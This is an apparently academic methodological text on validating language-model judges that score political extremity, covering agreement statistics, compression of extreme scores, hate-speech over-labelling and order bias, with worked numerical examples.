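Extreme texts are rare, so a random sample may contain almost none. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score segments of US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Only nine of the 86,131 segments scored below 10. To check the scores, the researchers drew a sample of 250 segments. They chose each one by picking a tenth of the scale at random, then a topic that occurred in that range, then a segment. The sample therefore covered the scale about evenly, except at the far liberal end, where there were very few segments.

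When the sample is chosen by the judge's own scores, coders are unlikely to see extreme texts that the judge wrongly scored as mild, because these sit among a very large number of texts that really are mild. It helps to choose part of the sample on other grounds, for example from parties that experts place at the ends of the scale, or from texts that a different model scores as extreme. Another part should be purely random, to show how the judge does on typical text.

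Adding extreme texts to the sample also raises the correlation between judge and coders, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the coders' scores are exact and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The correlation is about 0.89 in a sample whose true positions have a standard deviation of 3, but about 0.55 in a sample of milder texts with a standard deviation of 1. Correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their samples have a similar spread.

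Coders usually practise on texts outside the sample and discuss their disagreements. Then they code the sample separately, in random order, without seeing the judge's scores or, preferably, the speaker's name or party. Researchers differ on whether the discussion is fair to the model. The three coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* skipped the discussion because it would have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. According to the same paper, the coders in a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues first settled their differences on 20 practice texts. Researchers can keep the benefit of practice and avoid the unfairness by writing every decision from the discussion into the rubric and giving the judge the final version.

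The coders' own politics matter too. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their research assistants might share the liberal slant that some studies have found in GPT models. If so, the coders and the models would agree and both be wrong. A researcher who uses both left-wing and right-wing coders can at least see whether the two groups put the zero point in different places.

The benchmark for the judge is how well the coders agree with each other. If they hardly agree, a judge that disagrees with them has not necessarily failed. A judge will normally agree better with the average of three coders than with one coder, because the average contains less noise, so its agreement with the average should not be compared with the agreement between two individual coders. Texts that coders place on opposite sides of the midpoint should be analyzed separately, because averaging would make them look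 moderate.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Let x be the coders' score for a text and y the judge's. The most common statistic is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x - x̄)(y - ȳ) / √(Σ(x - x̄)² · Σ(y - ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation runs from -1 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. A judge that always gives half the human coders' score can therefore still have a perfect correlation with them.

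The mean absolute error is the average of |x - y|. It is measured in scale points, so halving or shifting the scores does increase it. But when most texts in a sample are mild, the error can be low even for a judge that cannot tell mild texts from extreme ones. If nine texts in ten belong at 0 and the tenth belongs at 4, a judge that always returns 0 has an error of only 0.4 points.

Weighted kappa compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. With squared distances as the weights,

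κ = 1 - (mean of (x - y)² for the same text) / (mean of (x - y)² over all pairings of a coder score with a judge score)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that always returns a rating of 0 gets a kappa of 0. Squaring the distances makes one error of four points count as much as sixteen errors of one point. Some researchers use unsquared distances, which give different values, so researchers should report the weights with any kappa they publish.

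Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but its chance level comes from all coders' scores pooled together. It also works with any number of coders and with texts that some coders skipped. For these reasons, researchers often use it to measure agreement between coders.

Kappa and alpha can both be low when almost all texts belong in the same category. *Observational Equivalence* had its coders answer yes or no about 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the answers were "yes". The coders agreed on more than 85% of those texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. A yes-or-no question about whether a text is extreme would have the same problem in a random sample, which is another reason to add extreme texts.

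None of these statistics shows where on the scale the errors occur. A judge can be accurate on mild texts and poor on radical ones and still get a good overall figure. The average error at each point of the coders' scale is therefore worth reporting too, and would show whether the judge systematically rates strong positions as too mild.

### The same scores, signed and folded

Suppose coders and a judge score four texts as follows:

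| Text | Coders, signed | Judge, signed | Coders, folded | Judge, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -4 | -2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | -1 | -3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | +1 | +3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | +4 | +2 | 4 | 2 |

The coders' and the judge's signed scores both average 0. The products of the paired scores add up to 8 + 3 + 3 + 8 = 22. The squared scores add up to 34 for the coders and 26 for the judge, so the correlation is 22 / √(34 × 26), or 0.74, which many researchers would accept.

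The folded scores average 2.5 for both the coders and the judge. The coders put A and D 1.5 points above that average and B and C 1.5 points below it. The judge puts A and D 0.5 points below it and B and C 0.5 points above. The correlation is -1, so the judge ranks the texts by extremity in the reverse of the coders' order.

| Statistic | Signed scores | Folded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.74 | -1.00 |
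| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.73 | -0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.77 | -0.40 |

The judge's mean absolute error is 2.0 in both columns, which is better than a constant guess for signed scores but worse than one for extremity. Giving every text a signed score of 0 would produce an error of 2.5, while giving every text an extremity of 2.5 would produce an error of 1.5.

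The signed statistics look good because the judge gets the side of every text right, and the side accounts for most of the spread in the scores. In a larger example, suppose the coders' scores are spread evenly over the eleven points from -5 to +5, and a judge can only distinguish left, neutral and right texts, which it scores as -3, 0 and +3. Its correlation with the coders and its weighted kappa are both 0.90, even though it rates all left and right texts as equally extreme.

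A test of lean therefore does not validate a measure of extremity. An extremity study needs the same statistics for the folded scores, separately for left-wing and right-wing texts, because a judge may be accurate on only one side. The study also has to recalculate the coders' agreement with each other from folded scores, because that figure is the fair benchmark for the judge. Agreement will often be lower than for signed scores, since telling left from right is the easier part of the task.

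### Agreement on whole documents

The highest correlations come from averages over many sentences. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated two of Le Mens and Gallego's tests with current models. One test used the 18 British manifestos from the 2016 crowd-sourcing study, in which four to six political scientists coded each sentence. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, scored the sentences one at a time. Its average scores for each manifesto correlated with the experts' placements at 0.977 on economic policy and 0.952 on social policy. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, reached 0.974 and 0.940.

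The other test used 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies, with crowd workers as the coders. The correlations were 0.947 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.905 for Qwen, and 0.81 for JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

These results are strong for lean, but they concern signed averages. All 18 manifestos come from the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats, so they include no party from the far left or far right. A judge that could do little more than tell Labour from the Conservatives would probably get a respectable correlation.

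Benoit and colleagues covered a wider range of parties, with 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Their scores typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92 after they averaged up to 18 scores for each manifesto and issue. Three models each scored three summaries twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

The experts in those surveys placed parties rather than coding texts. They drew on everything they knew about each party and were not asked to read the manifestos. The median party had 12 or 16 experts, depending on the survey. The comparison shows that the models and the experts largely agree on parties' signed positions. The researchers also compared the distributions of scores and found a close match on economic, social, immigration and EU policy. This check can detect a difference in spread that a correlation alone would miss, but the distributions can match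 even when the scores for individual parties are wrong.

Benoit and colleagues had no expert survey to compare with the scores for 23 coalition agreements, so they tested the scores against a theory. Many models of government formation predict that a coalition's position on an issue lies between those of its member parties, since otherwise every member could gain by moving it. The language models' scores fitted this prediction significantly better than hand-coded ones did. The test is weak evidence about extremity, because a judge that pulled every score halfway to the midpoint would not change which coalitions lie within their members' range.

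### Agreement on single texts

Extremity studies often need scores for individual texts, where errors are less likely to cancel out. In the television study by Dutta and colleagues, three trained research assistants rated all 250 segments, each about 800 words long, from -5 to +5. GPT-4o's scores correlated with their average at 0.92. Weighted kappa was 0.87 between the model and individual coders and 0.88 between the coders, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model did as well on segments broadcast after its training data ended (0.94) as on earlier ones (0.92), so it had not just memorised the coverage.

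A correlation of 0.92 is close to the 0.90 of the invented judge that could only tell left, neutral and right, but this does not mean that GPT-4o had the same limitation. The coders' own disagreements lower the correlation, and GPT-4o's scores also separate programmes on the same side. On Fox News, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and the milder *Special Report* 68.1. However, the agreement figures are for signed scores, and some of the study's findings use folded ones, such as "partisanship strength", which Dutta and colleagues measure as |score - 50|. They report that Fox News was more partisan than MSNBC on every topic by this measure.

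That comparison depends on where neutral coverage belongs on the scale. From 2017 to 2020, the median score averaged 74.9 for Fox News and 34.3 for MSNBC, or 24.9 and 15.7 points from 50. If neutral coverage belonged at 54.6, both would be 20.3 points away. An error that large seems unlikely, because the medians for ABC, CBS and NBC were between 49.5 and 50, and four other models reproduced the asymmetry. Still, the direct check would be to convert the research assistants' scores to distances from 50 and compare those.

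Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to score chatbots' answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda was the only human coder and scored 700 answers from a pilot study in two passes. The judges classified 527 of these answers as refusals to take a position and disagreed about how to classify another 28, which left 145 with a score. For those 145, the average of the two judges' scores correlated with Timoneda's scores at 0.74, and weighted kappa was 0.71. The judges were within one point of Timoneda's score on 78% of answers and matched it exactly on 28%. They scored the answers 0.54 points lower on average, because their rubric put "legal with limits" lower on the scale than Timoneda did.

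None of the hand-coded scores was below 5, because the pilot chatbot never argued for restricting abortion. This narrow range lowers the correlation. It also makes the study close to a test of extremity on one side, because folding scores that are all at or above the midpoint only subtracts 5 and leaves the correlation unchanged. The study cannot show whether the judges would do as well on arguments for a ban or would treat the two sides equally.

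The judges left 555 answers without a score. Timoneda had given 347 of them a 5 and the other 208 a 6 or 7, so the coder saw a slight lean in over a third. An extremity study that drops such texts loses mild positions, which raises its average extremity. Studies should therefore report agreement on which texts to score separately from agreement on the scores.

The lowest correlation, 0.63, comes from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, which compared the average rating of three volunteers with that of three open-weight judges. The volunteers were unpaid, came from the researchers' laboratory and had not worked on the project. They saw three calibration examples and then rated 100 chatbot answers, again for signed lean. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.73. The correlation is probably lower than it would be for the whole study,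 because the researchers deliberately chose the experimental condition in which the judges agreed least with each other. The paper doesn't report how well the volunteers agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether the low correlation is due to the judges or the volunteers.

### Why the figures differ

Averaging explains much of the gap between documents and single texts. The British manifestos have about 1,000 sentences each. If a judge's errors on single sentences are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the manifesto's average is only about 0.06 points. Averaging does not remove an error that recurs in every sentence. The television study shows the effect of averaging with everything else held constant. Dutta and colleagues trained a small network to imitate GPT-4o's scores. The correlation between the network's scores and GPT-4o's was 0.896 for single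 segments and 0.976 for whole episodes, which have eight or nine segments on average.

Agreement depends at least as much on how many texts the coders find difficult, and what kind of texts those are. *Observational Equivalence* found far lower agreement than most of the studies above, and its coders disagreed as much as the models did. Alpha among the three coders, all political science PhD students, ranged from 0.87 for recognising negative campaigning to -0.02 for recognising emotive rhetoric. In the seven of its studies where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and twelve of the thirteen models agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same twelve models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

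The paper then classed a text as clear if two of the coders gave the same answer and ambiguous if they didn't, and compared the models with the third coder. In the seven studies with better agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The question was yes or no, so coin tosses would match half the time. A judge's overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many ambiguous texts the sample contains.

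These coders had no practice and no discussion, so a trained team would probably agree more. They also gave yes-or-no labels rather than rating degrees of extremity. A revised codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases raised the coders' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64 on whether a text referred to an adversary's domestic politics. Several of the newer models then reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

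Some studies remove the difficult texts before calculating agreement. Timoneda dropped 15 answers on which the two passes of hand-coding differed by two points or more, and another four that the coder had marked as doubtful. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested whether models could identify tweets about content moderation, but scored them only on tweets that two trained assistants had labelled the same way. This removed 6% of one sample and 14% of the other. Excluding difficult texts is a reasonable way to get a clean answer key, but the result then describes the judge's performance on easier texts than those it will be used to rate.

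A text can also be hard to score because it is incomplete. When Timoneda's script pressed chatbots for a direct answer on whether Nazism was evil, many replied only "Yes". The judges saw the reply without the question, and in many cases one judge scored it 5 and the other 0 on a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation. Timoneda corrected these scores with a rule that took the question into account. Coders who see the conversation will disagree with a judge that sees only the reply, and the prompt, rather than the model, will be the cause of the disagreement.

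The type of coder also matters. In *Observational Equivalence*, crowd workers agreed with the three PhD students consistently less than the newer models did. Even country specialists differ widely. In one of the surveys that Benoit and colleagues used, they placed parties on a scale from 1 to 20, and their scores for the same party typically had a standard deviation of 3.3, or about 1.7 points on a scale from -5 to +5. Averaging 12 or 16 such experts gives a fairly stable benchmark, whereas relying on three volunteers or a single author gives a much noisier one.

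### Whether models beat experts

In the heading of their summary of the manifesto study, Benoit and colleagues claim that language models can locate policy positions "Better Than Experts". Agreement with the expert surveys can't establish this, because treating the experts' average as correct counts every departure from it as a model error, even where the model is right.

The same study estimates how high the correlation could go. The researchers randomly split each country's experts into two halves, correlated the halves' average scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlation was typically around 0.90, but somewhat lower for decentralisation and the environment. They treat this as the upper limit for a model, and by that standard correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 leave almost no room for improvement.

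The limit is a little too low, because half a panel is noisier than the full panels used as the benchmark. With the standard correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a full panel is 2 × 0.90 / (1 + 0.90), or about 0.95. If the experts' errors are independent, a perfect measure would correlate with the panel's average at √0.95, or about 0.97. The models did very well, but their scores still differed from the experts', at least partly because the experts knew things that the manifestos left out.

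Another argument for the models is their consistency. On four of the six issues, Benoit and colleagues report reliability of typically 0.90 or above, both when a model scored the same manifesto again and when different models scored it. They contrast this with 0.3 to 0.5 for trained people using the Manifesto Project's coding scheme. However, those people had a different task, sorting sentences into categories, and high reliability doesn't establish validity. The models' scores also correlated much better with the expert surveys than the Manifesto Project's did. This is good evidence that the models beat one form of hand-coding, but it doesn't show that they beat experts.

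A fairer test would leave out one expert at a time and measure how close that expert and the model each come to the average of the rest. A model that comes closer than most individual experts predicts expert opinion better than a typical expert does. Because individual experts vary so much, Benoit and colleagues call this kind of test "a very soft target". To show that a model is better than the whole panel, a researcher needs evidence from outside the panel. One option is a new, blind review of the texts on which the model and the experts disagree most, like the one Licht and colleagues did of survey answers.

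Another option is to write sets of texts so that the order of extremity within each set is known in advance. Three versions of the housing leaflet could demand that the state take over homes left empty for ten years, homes left empty for one year, or all homes. A matching set could propose selling off a tenth of public housing, half of it, or all of it. Experts and the judge would score the texts in random order, without being told that they form sets. The rubric would still have to define how a step to the left compares in size with a step to the right before either the experts' or the judge's scores could be called more accurate on that question.

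## Strong positions scored too mild or too severe

Suppose coders place five speeches at -4, -2, 0, +2 and +4, and the judge returns exactly half of each score.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | -4 | -2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 2.4 |
| Judge | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 1.2 |

This is compression. The judge's scores cover a narrower range than the coders', so strong positions look milder. The correlation is 1 both before and after folding, so neither figure reveals that mean extremity is half what it should be.

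The judge's scores understate real changes by the same factor. If a party's speeches move from an average extremity of 2 to 3, the judge's average moves from 1 to 1.5. Counts can be distorted even more. A researcher who classes texts scoring 3 or more as extreme finds two extreme speeches in the coders' scores and none in the judge's.

Compression can also affect only one side. If the judge halves the two left-wing scores and gets the others right, it returns -2, -1, 0, +2 and +4. The right-wing speeches now look twice as extreme as the left-wing ones, yet its scores still correlate at 0.98 with the coders' scores.

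### Finding compression in a validation sample

To measure compression, a researcher can fit a straight line through the texts that both the coders and the judge have scored:

judge = a + b × coders

The slope b is how much the judge's score changes, on average, when the coders' score changes by one point. It is 0.5 in the first example, 1 for a judge without compression, and above 1 for a judge that exaggerates differences. The intercept a is the judge's score for a text that the coders put at 0, so it measures a shift in the judge's zero point, which is a separate error. Compression can be one-sided, so it makes sense to also fit left-wing and right-wing texts separately.

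Coders' errors make the slope look too small. The texts with the highest coder scores include some that the coders overrated, and even a perfect judge will score those lower. If 80% of the variance in the coders' scores reflects real differences between texts (a reliability of 0.8), a perfect judge would get a slope of about 0.8. An observed slope of 0.6 then suggests a true slope of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, meaning the judge shrinks differences between texts by 25% rather than 40%.

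Some researchers instead predict the coders' scores from the judge's. Compression then gives a slope above 1, and the judge that halves every score gets a slope of 2. Random errors in the judge's scores lower the slope here, which hides compression rather than making it appear where there is none.

The reversed line also helps tell compression from reasonable caution. Suppose a judge can't distinguish texts at 2 from texts at 4, and the two are equally common, so it gives them all a 3. The radical texts come out too mild, but the texts the judge scored 3 still average 3 according to the coders. If the judge hedges like this along the whole scale, the reversed slope stays at 1. A reversed slope above 1 means the scores are milder than the judge's uncertainty justifies.

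Plotting the judge's extremity score minus the coders' against the coders' score shows where on the scale the errors are. For the halving judge, the points fall from 0 at the centre to -2 at an extremity of 4. Some downward slope appears even without compression, because errors can only raise a folded score of 0 and can only lower one at the end of the scale.

A fairer comparison groups the texts by one coder's signed score, then compares the judge's average in each group with the other coders' average. The other coders' errors did not influence the grouping, so they should largely cancel out. If the differences on single texts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average difference in a group of 25 texts has a standard error of 0.3 points. That is small enough to detect a loss of two points at the ends of the scale, but not a loss of a quarter of a point.

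### Speeches, tweets and news sentences

The most direct evidence on political text comes from research on populism. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) gave language models an adapted version of the training material for Global Populism Database coders, including ten example speeches with their scores and the reasons for them. The models scored each of 12 speeches by David Cameron, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Milo Đukanović five times, from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). Two or three trained coders had scored each speech.

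Most of the models scored the least populist speeches too high and the most populist ones too low. When the researchers predicted the coders' scores from the models', the average slope was above 1 for all ten model versions, ranging from 1.04 for Qwen3 235B with reasoning to 1.33 for GPT-oss 20B. GPT-5's average scores for the four Erdoğan speeches show the effect:

| Speech | Coders | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
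|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Famous | 1.93 | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| Ribbon-cutting | 1.73 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| International | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's scores for all 12 speeches correlated at 0.94 with the coders'. But the coders scored the campaign speech 1.8 points above the international one, while GPT-5 scored it only 0.88 points above. With high reasoning, the gap was 1.52 points. GPT-5's high-reasoning scores were also close to the coders' at the low end of the scale, except for a Đukanović speech that one coder had scored 0 and another 1. The remaining error was mainly a tendency to score very populist speeches too low.

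The sample is too small to measure compression reliably. Only three speeches had a coder score above 0.5, and all three were Erdoğan's, so the results for the top of the scale depend on one politician. Half of the speeches had a coder score of exactly 0, where a model can only err by scoring too high.

A slope also gives little information about the weakest models. Llama 4 Scout gave Erdoğan's famous speech 1.54 but the campaign speech only 0.20, against the coders' 2. It failed to detect the populism in the campaign speech, and rescaling its scores would not correct that.

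Populism also differs from extremity, and its scale has an extreme at only one end. For party positions, which are scored on a scale with two extremes, Benoit and colleagues found that the models' scores for manifestos were distributed much like the experts' on four policy areas, so compression is not inevitable.

A judge that chooses between categories can label strong positions as neutral. Kotte had three models with about 7 billion parameters label 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it or neither. In the dataset's own labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against. Given a plain instruction, Zephyr labelled 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9% that way. A researcher relying on any of the three would have reported that only a minority of the tweets opposed abortion.

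Kotte tried three other prompts. One told the model that it was deeply committed to safety and fairness, one called it a deterministic classification function, and one let it reason briefly before answering. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the estimates ranged from 25.0% to 53.9%, so none reached the true share. The prompt that allowed reasoning produced the best result, raising Mistral's estimate by ten points, but it lowered Qwen's by three.

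These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the test covers one subject on one platform. Kotte reports the models' estimates only for opposition to abortion. If the models undercounted support just as badly, they were avoiding strong positions in general, but if they counted it correctly, the cause may be a political lean.

When a judge labels a sentence neutral even though it takes a position, the effect on the document's extremity score depends on whether the rubric turns neutral labels into "NA" or 0. If coders place every sentence of a document at -4 and the judge finds no position in half of them, the document's average stays at -4 with "NA" but falls to -2 with 0. Even with "NA", a judge that misses mainly the milder sentences in a document will make it look more extreme than it is.

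In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, five models from 2026 scored sentences from US news. Depending on the rating scale, the models put 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle third of the scale, while only 19% of the dataset's labels were "centre".

The labels describe the outlets, so this gap doesn't measure the size of an error. A judge that reads only the sentence should place many sentences from partisan outlets in the middle, and nobody has established how many. People rated the same sentences for biased language and for how opinionated they were, but not for where they fell from left to right.

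On the same 16 scales, the same models put only 8% to 27% of film reviews in the middle third, a somewhat smaller share than in the human ratings. So these models don't generally avoid the ends of a scale. Part of the difference probably comes from averaging, since each review's human score is the mean of 20 people's ratings, and disagreement among them pulls the mean toward the middle.

The evidence of compression in recent models is stronger outside politics. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares language models with trained human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. The analysis includes a check that errors in the human marks didn't create this pattern. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*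 (2026), a paper on clinical ratings, cites earlier work that found model judges avoiding extreme scores. Almost all of that work was on tasks such as summaries and dialogue.

### Harmful labels applied too readily

The same model can be too mild on one task and too severe on another. Mistral and Qwen had missed much of the opposition to abortion, but when Kotte gave the three models 500 tweets to check for hate speech, Mistral flagged 60.4% of the tweets that weren't hateful and Qwen flagged 53.3%. Mistral estimated the share of hate speech at 75.2% and Qwen at 70.6%, while the true share was 43.0%. A researcher therefore can't assume that a judge that is cautious on one task will be cautious on another.

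Zephyr's estimate that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful was exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others. An average extremity score can also be right by cancellation if a judge scores moderate texts too high and radical ones too low. The scores would then understate the difference between the two groups, which may be what the study is meant to measure, and the average would not reveal the error.

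Newer models also flag hate speech more readily than people do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with the people who had labelled a large collection of social media comments. Each rater answers ten questions about a comment, from whether it is respectful to whether it calls for mass killing. The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the comment, the question and the rater:

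log(P(k) / P(k-1)) = θ - δ - α - τ

P(k) is the probability that the rater picks answer k, and k-1 is the answer one step less hateful. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a hateful answer to the question, and τ is the extra step needed to reach answer k. α, called severity, is the rater's own contribution.

A rater with high severity calls fewer comments hateful, just as a severe examiner gives fewer high marks. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they applied hateful labels more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people at -0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest at -1.27. These values make the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers about 1.2 and 3.6 times those of a rater at 0.

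The models' bias also differed by question. After adjusting for each model's overall severity, the models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it was dehumanizing, called for violence or called for mass killing. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the country's language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also said that it called for mass killing, compared with one of the nine models.

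Sachdeva and Boudol conclude from such cases that the models read the most serious questions literally and apply the general label broadly. The same might happen with political texts. A judge could say yes too often when asked whether a text is "extremist", but when asked whether it demands an end to private property, say yes only if the text uses nearly those words. Nobody in this study rated political positions, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by asking a judge both questions about the same texts.

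Checking whether the models agreed with each other would not have revealed the problem. On the hate speech question, they agreed with each other more than people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 versus 0.66), but of the ten questions, this was the one on which they agreed least with the typical human answer.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that developers train chat models to be even-handed on contested subjects and careful about harmful content, and this training could also affect how the models label other people's texts. Kotte considers the results consistent with this explanation but doesn't claim to have shown it, because the three models also differ in their underlying model and training data. Sachdeva and Boudol likewise suggest, without testing it, that safety training explains the broad use of the hate speech label. A proper test would compare one model's labels for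 the same texts before and after this training, which neither study did.

Kotte's safety prompt provides weak evidence against the simplest version of the idea. If training models to be safe makes them overuse the hate speech label, a prompt that stresses safety should make them use it more. All three models used it slightly less, with estimates falling by 2 to 5 points. But a sentence in a prompt is a weak substitute for training, and changes this small could be chance in a sample of 500 tweets.

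Instructions in the prompt may also make scores too mild or too severe. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* instructed the model to score unclear evidence at the midpoint and to use the whole scale, including the ends, when the evidence supported it. Both instructions appeared in every condition, so the experiment can't measure the effect of either. The midpoint instruction must add some middle scores, because it tells the model to give one when in doubt. It isn't the only cause, since Kotte's models drifted towards the neutral label without being told to use it when unsure. The rubric for the housing leaflet avoids the midpoint instruction by reserving 5 for texts that argue for a middle position.

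Averaging over neutral sentences makes a document look milder, whether human coders or a model scored it. If both score sentence by sentence and treat neutral ones the same way, averaging creates no disagreement between them. Averaging also can't explain the results for tweets and news sentences, which the models scored one at a time, or for populism, where each model gave each whole speech a single score.

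The probability-weighted scores that Licht and colleagues recommend can themselves compress ratings a little. Suppose a judge on a 1-to-9 scale gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.1. The most likely answer is 9, but the weighted score is 8.5, so the extremity, measured from the midpoint, falls from 4 to 3.5. At the end of a scale, any uncertainty pulls the weighted score inwards, and averaging repeated runs has the same effect. The method is still worth using because it orders texts better, but the slope should then be calculated from the weighted scores, not the single digits.

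In the study by Jung and colleagues, having the same model reason more lowered the slope from 1.31 to 1.17 for GPT-5 and from 1.17 to 1.04 for Qwen3, which means less compression in both. This is suggestive at best, because the study used only 12 speeches. In Kotte's experiment, a short written reasoning step helped one model noticeably but made another worse.

### Whether larger and newer models still do it

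Better models seem to have reduced the problem in some tasks but not removed it. In the populism study, Qwen3 and GPT-5 with reasoning, both from 2025, had the smallest errors but still scored the most populist speeches too low. Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found a correlation of 0.52 between general capability and severity, meaning that more capable models, like people, tended to apply hateful labels less readily. Capability explains only about a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same company could differ widely.

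Essay marking doesn't fit this trend. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, scored the Brazilian essays an average of 189 points below the human scores, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above. On a different set of essays, pairs of trained human markers differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%.

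We still have no good estimate for political extremity itself in 2026 models. The news study tested current models but had no position labels for individual sentences, and the populism study had suitable coders but only three speeches near the top of its scale. A useful test would need a few hundred texts that trained coders have placed along the whole scale, with enough at both ends to calculate separate slopes for the left and the right. Running the judge on them with and without the midpoint instruction would also show how much of the mildness of its ratings comes from the prompt.

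## Effects of order and length

A text's length and its place in the prompt can change the judge's answer even if the text's politics stay the same. Almost all measurements of these effects come from studies in which a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. These studies show how to test an extremity judge, but not how large the effects will be when the question is about politics.

### First and second place in a pair

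Suppose a judge has to say which of two speeches is further right, and the speeches are in fact equally far right. A fair judge would pick each of them half the time, while a judge with position bias picks the one in a particular place more often. One extra term in the Bradley-Terry model captures this:

logit P(first chosen) = z₁ - z₂ + b

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, z₁ and z₂ are the scores of the texts shown first and second, and b is the advantage of coming first. If the scores are equal, the logit is just b. With b = 0.4 the odds are e^0.4, or about 1.49 to 1, so the judge picks the first text about 60% of the time. A negative b favours the second text.

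The bias distorts results most when the order follows a pattern. Suppose an extremity study always shows the judge a reference passage first and the text being rated second, and asks which is further right. With b = 0.4, every rated text appears 0.4 further left than it is. Two texts that lie 1 point to the left and 1 point to the right of the reference therefore get extremity scores of 1.4 and 0.6. If the judge were asked which is further left, every rated text would appear 0.4 further right instead.

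At temperature zero, the bias changes a verdict only if it is larger than the difference between the texts' scores. With b = 0.4, the judge picks the first text when the two scores are less than 0.4 apart, and otherwise picks the right one. Position bias should therefore appear mainly in close pairs.

The closest available test to one on political text is consistent with this. Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV compare pairs of survey answers in both orders. In one study, it judged which answer showed more knowledge of interest rates. In the other, it judged which showed more uncertainty about what would happen if the US debt ceiling weren't raised. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Repeating the same request changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of the changes came from the order. In the interest-rate study, swapping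 the answers changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where JEV had given its choice a probability below 0.5 (possible because a tie was a third option), but in almost none where the probability was above 0.85.

JEV leaned slightly towards the second answer in the interest-rate study and showed almost no lean in the other study, although its developer reports a lean towards the first option. Researchers should therefore re-estimate b for each new question, even with the same judge.

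### What swapping the order repairs

The standard remedy for order effects is to show the model each pair of texts twice, once in each order. The logit of choosing a given text is d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is how much more extreme the model judges it than the other text, and b is the bias toward the first text. The average of the two logits is d, and half their difference is b.

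Many researchers average the two probabilities instead, as Licht and colleagues did. This works well if the bias is small. For example, a text that should win 75% of the time has a lead of about 1.1. With b = 0.4, it wins 82% of the time from first place and 67% from second, and the average of 74% is nearly right. With b = 2, the two figures are 96% and 29%, and their average of 62% corresponds to a lead of only 0.5. Averaging probabilities therefore compresses the scores when the bias is strong, and fitting b in the model avoids this.

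A cruder rule accepts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise records a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule with five judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive. For three judges, agreement with the correct labels fell by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points because the rule discarded correct verdicts. The same rule helped a little on ordinary chatbot answers. For an extremity study, keeping both verdicts and weighing them in the pairwise model makes more sense.

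Swapping the order of two texts also can't correct a preference for something in the texts themselves. A judge that favours long or angry texts will favour them in either position.

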